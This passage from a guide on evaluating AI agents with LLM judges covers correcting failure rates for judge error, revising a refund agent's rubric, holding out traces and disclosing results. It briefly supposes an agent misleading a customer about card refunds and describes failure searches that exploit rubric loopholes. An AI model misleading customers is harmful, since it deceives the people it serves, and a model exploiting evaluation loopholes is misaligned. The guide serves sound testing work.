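A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless traces it passes. If the judge flags 10% of traces, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected failure rate is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. If the specificity is really 0.92, the corrected rate drops to 2.4%. When failures are rare, the correction therefore requires many human-labeled harmless traces to estimate specificity precisely. These traces should come from the same search, because a search may find traces that are unusually likely to confuse the judge.

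### Revise the specification

The first step in a revision is to sort the false failures by cause, since each cause needs a different change:

| Why the report was false | What to change |
|---|---|
| the judge attributed a customer's false claim to the agent | the judge or its instructions |
| the rubric covered an example of a bad reply, written for staff training | the wording of the rule |
| the tool results contradicted each other | the rules for building scenarios |
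| the software misread the judge's verdict | the software |

The tester then applies the revised specification to the old traces, which takes little time if the tester has saved them. In the study with the "INCORRECT" bug, generating the conversations took hours, but rescoring them took minutes.

The old traces should include confirmed failures as well as false ones. Suppose the owner limits the R3 rubric to false statements that the agent presents as the shop's policy. The staff-training example would then pass, but so might an agent that tells a customer, "Most people find they can't get a card refund." The owner would catch this by reading every trace whose verdict changed.

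The owner should set some traces aside when revising a rule, because the revised rule may fit only the cases they have read. Wahi adjusted a judge until it matched 80% of the reference scores for 15 sets of code, but it matched only 51.9% across all 54 sets. Part of the gap may be because a model produced the reference scores for 39 of the sets.

The tester should set these traces aside before anyone starts revising the rule, and keep near-duplicates in the same group. The tester also needs enough of them. Wahi's smaller test sets had only four to eight held-out cases, so a single case could change the result by 12 to 25 percentage points. If the owner reads the held-out failures and changes the rule again, the next test needs new traces.

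Finally, the revised specification needs a new search. The old traces came from a search that exploited the old wording, and the new wording may have different loopholes.

### What to disclose

Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. A report on the refund agent's third rule could avoid this with a short table:

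| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| specification version | R3 rubric, version 2, with the full text and the failure threshold |
| search budget | 10,000 traces, one per scenario, plus 10 replays of each reported failure |
| guide score | quick rubric score, with the name of the judge model |
| verdict method | full rubric, applied by a different judge model |
| confirmed share | 60 of 60 randomly chosen reports, so fewer than about 5% are false |
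| missed failures | 2 found in 200 randomly chosen traces from the other 9,600 |

If the report also gives a failure rate, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether the rate is corrected for the judge's errors, how many labeled examples the correction used, and which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers.
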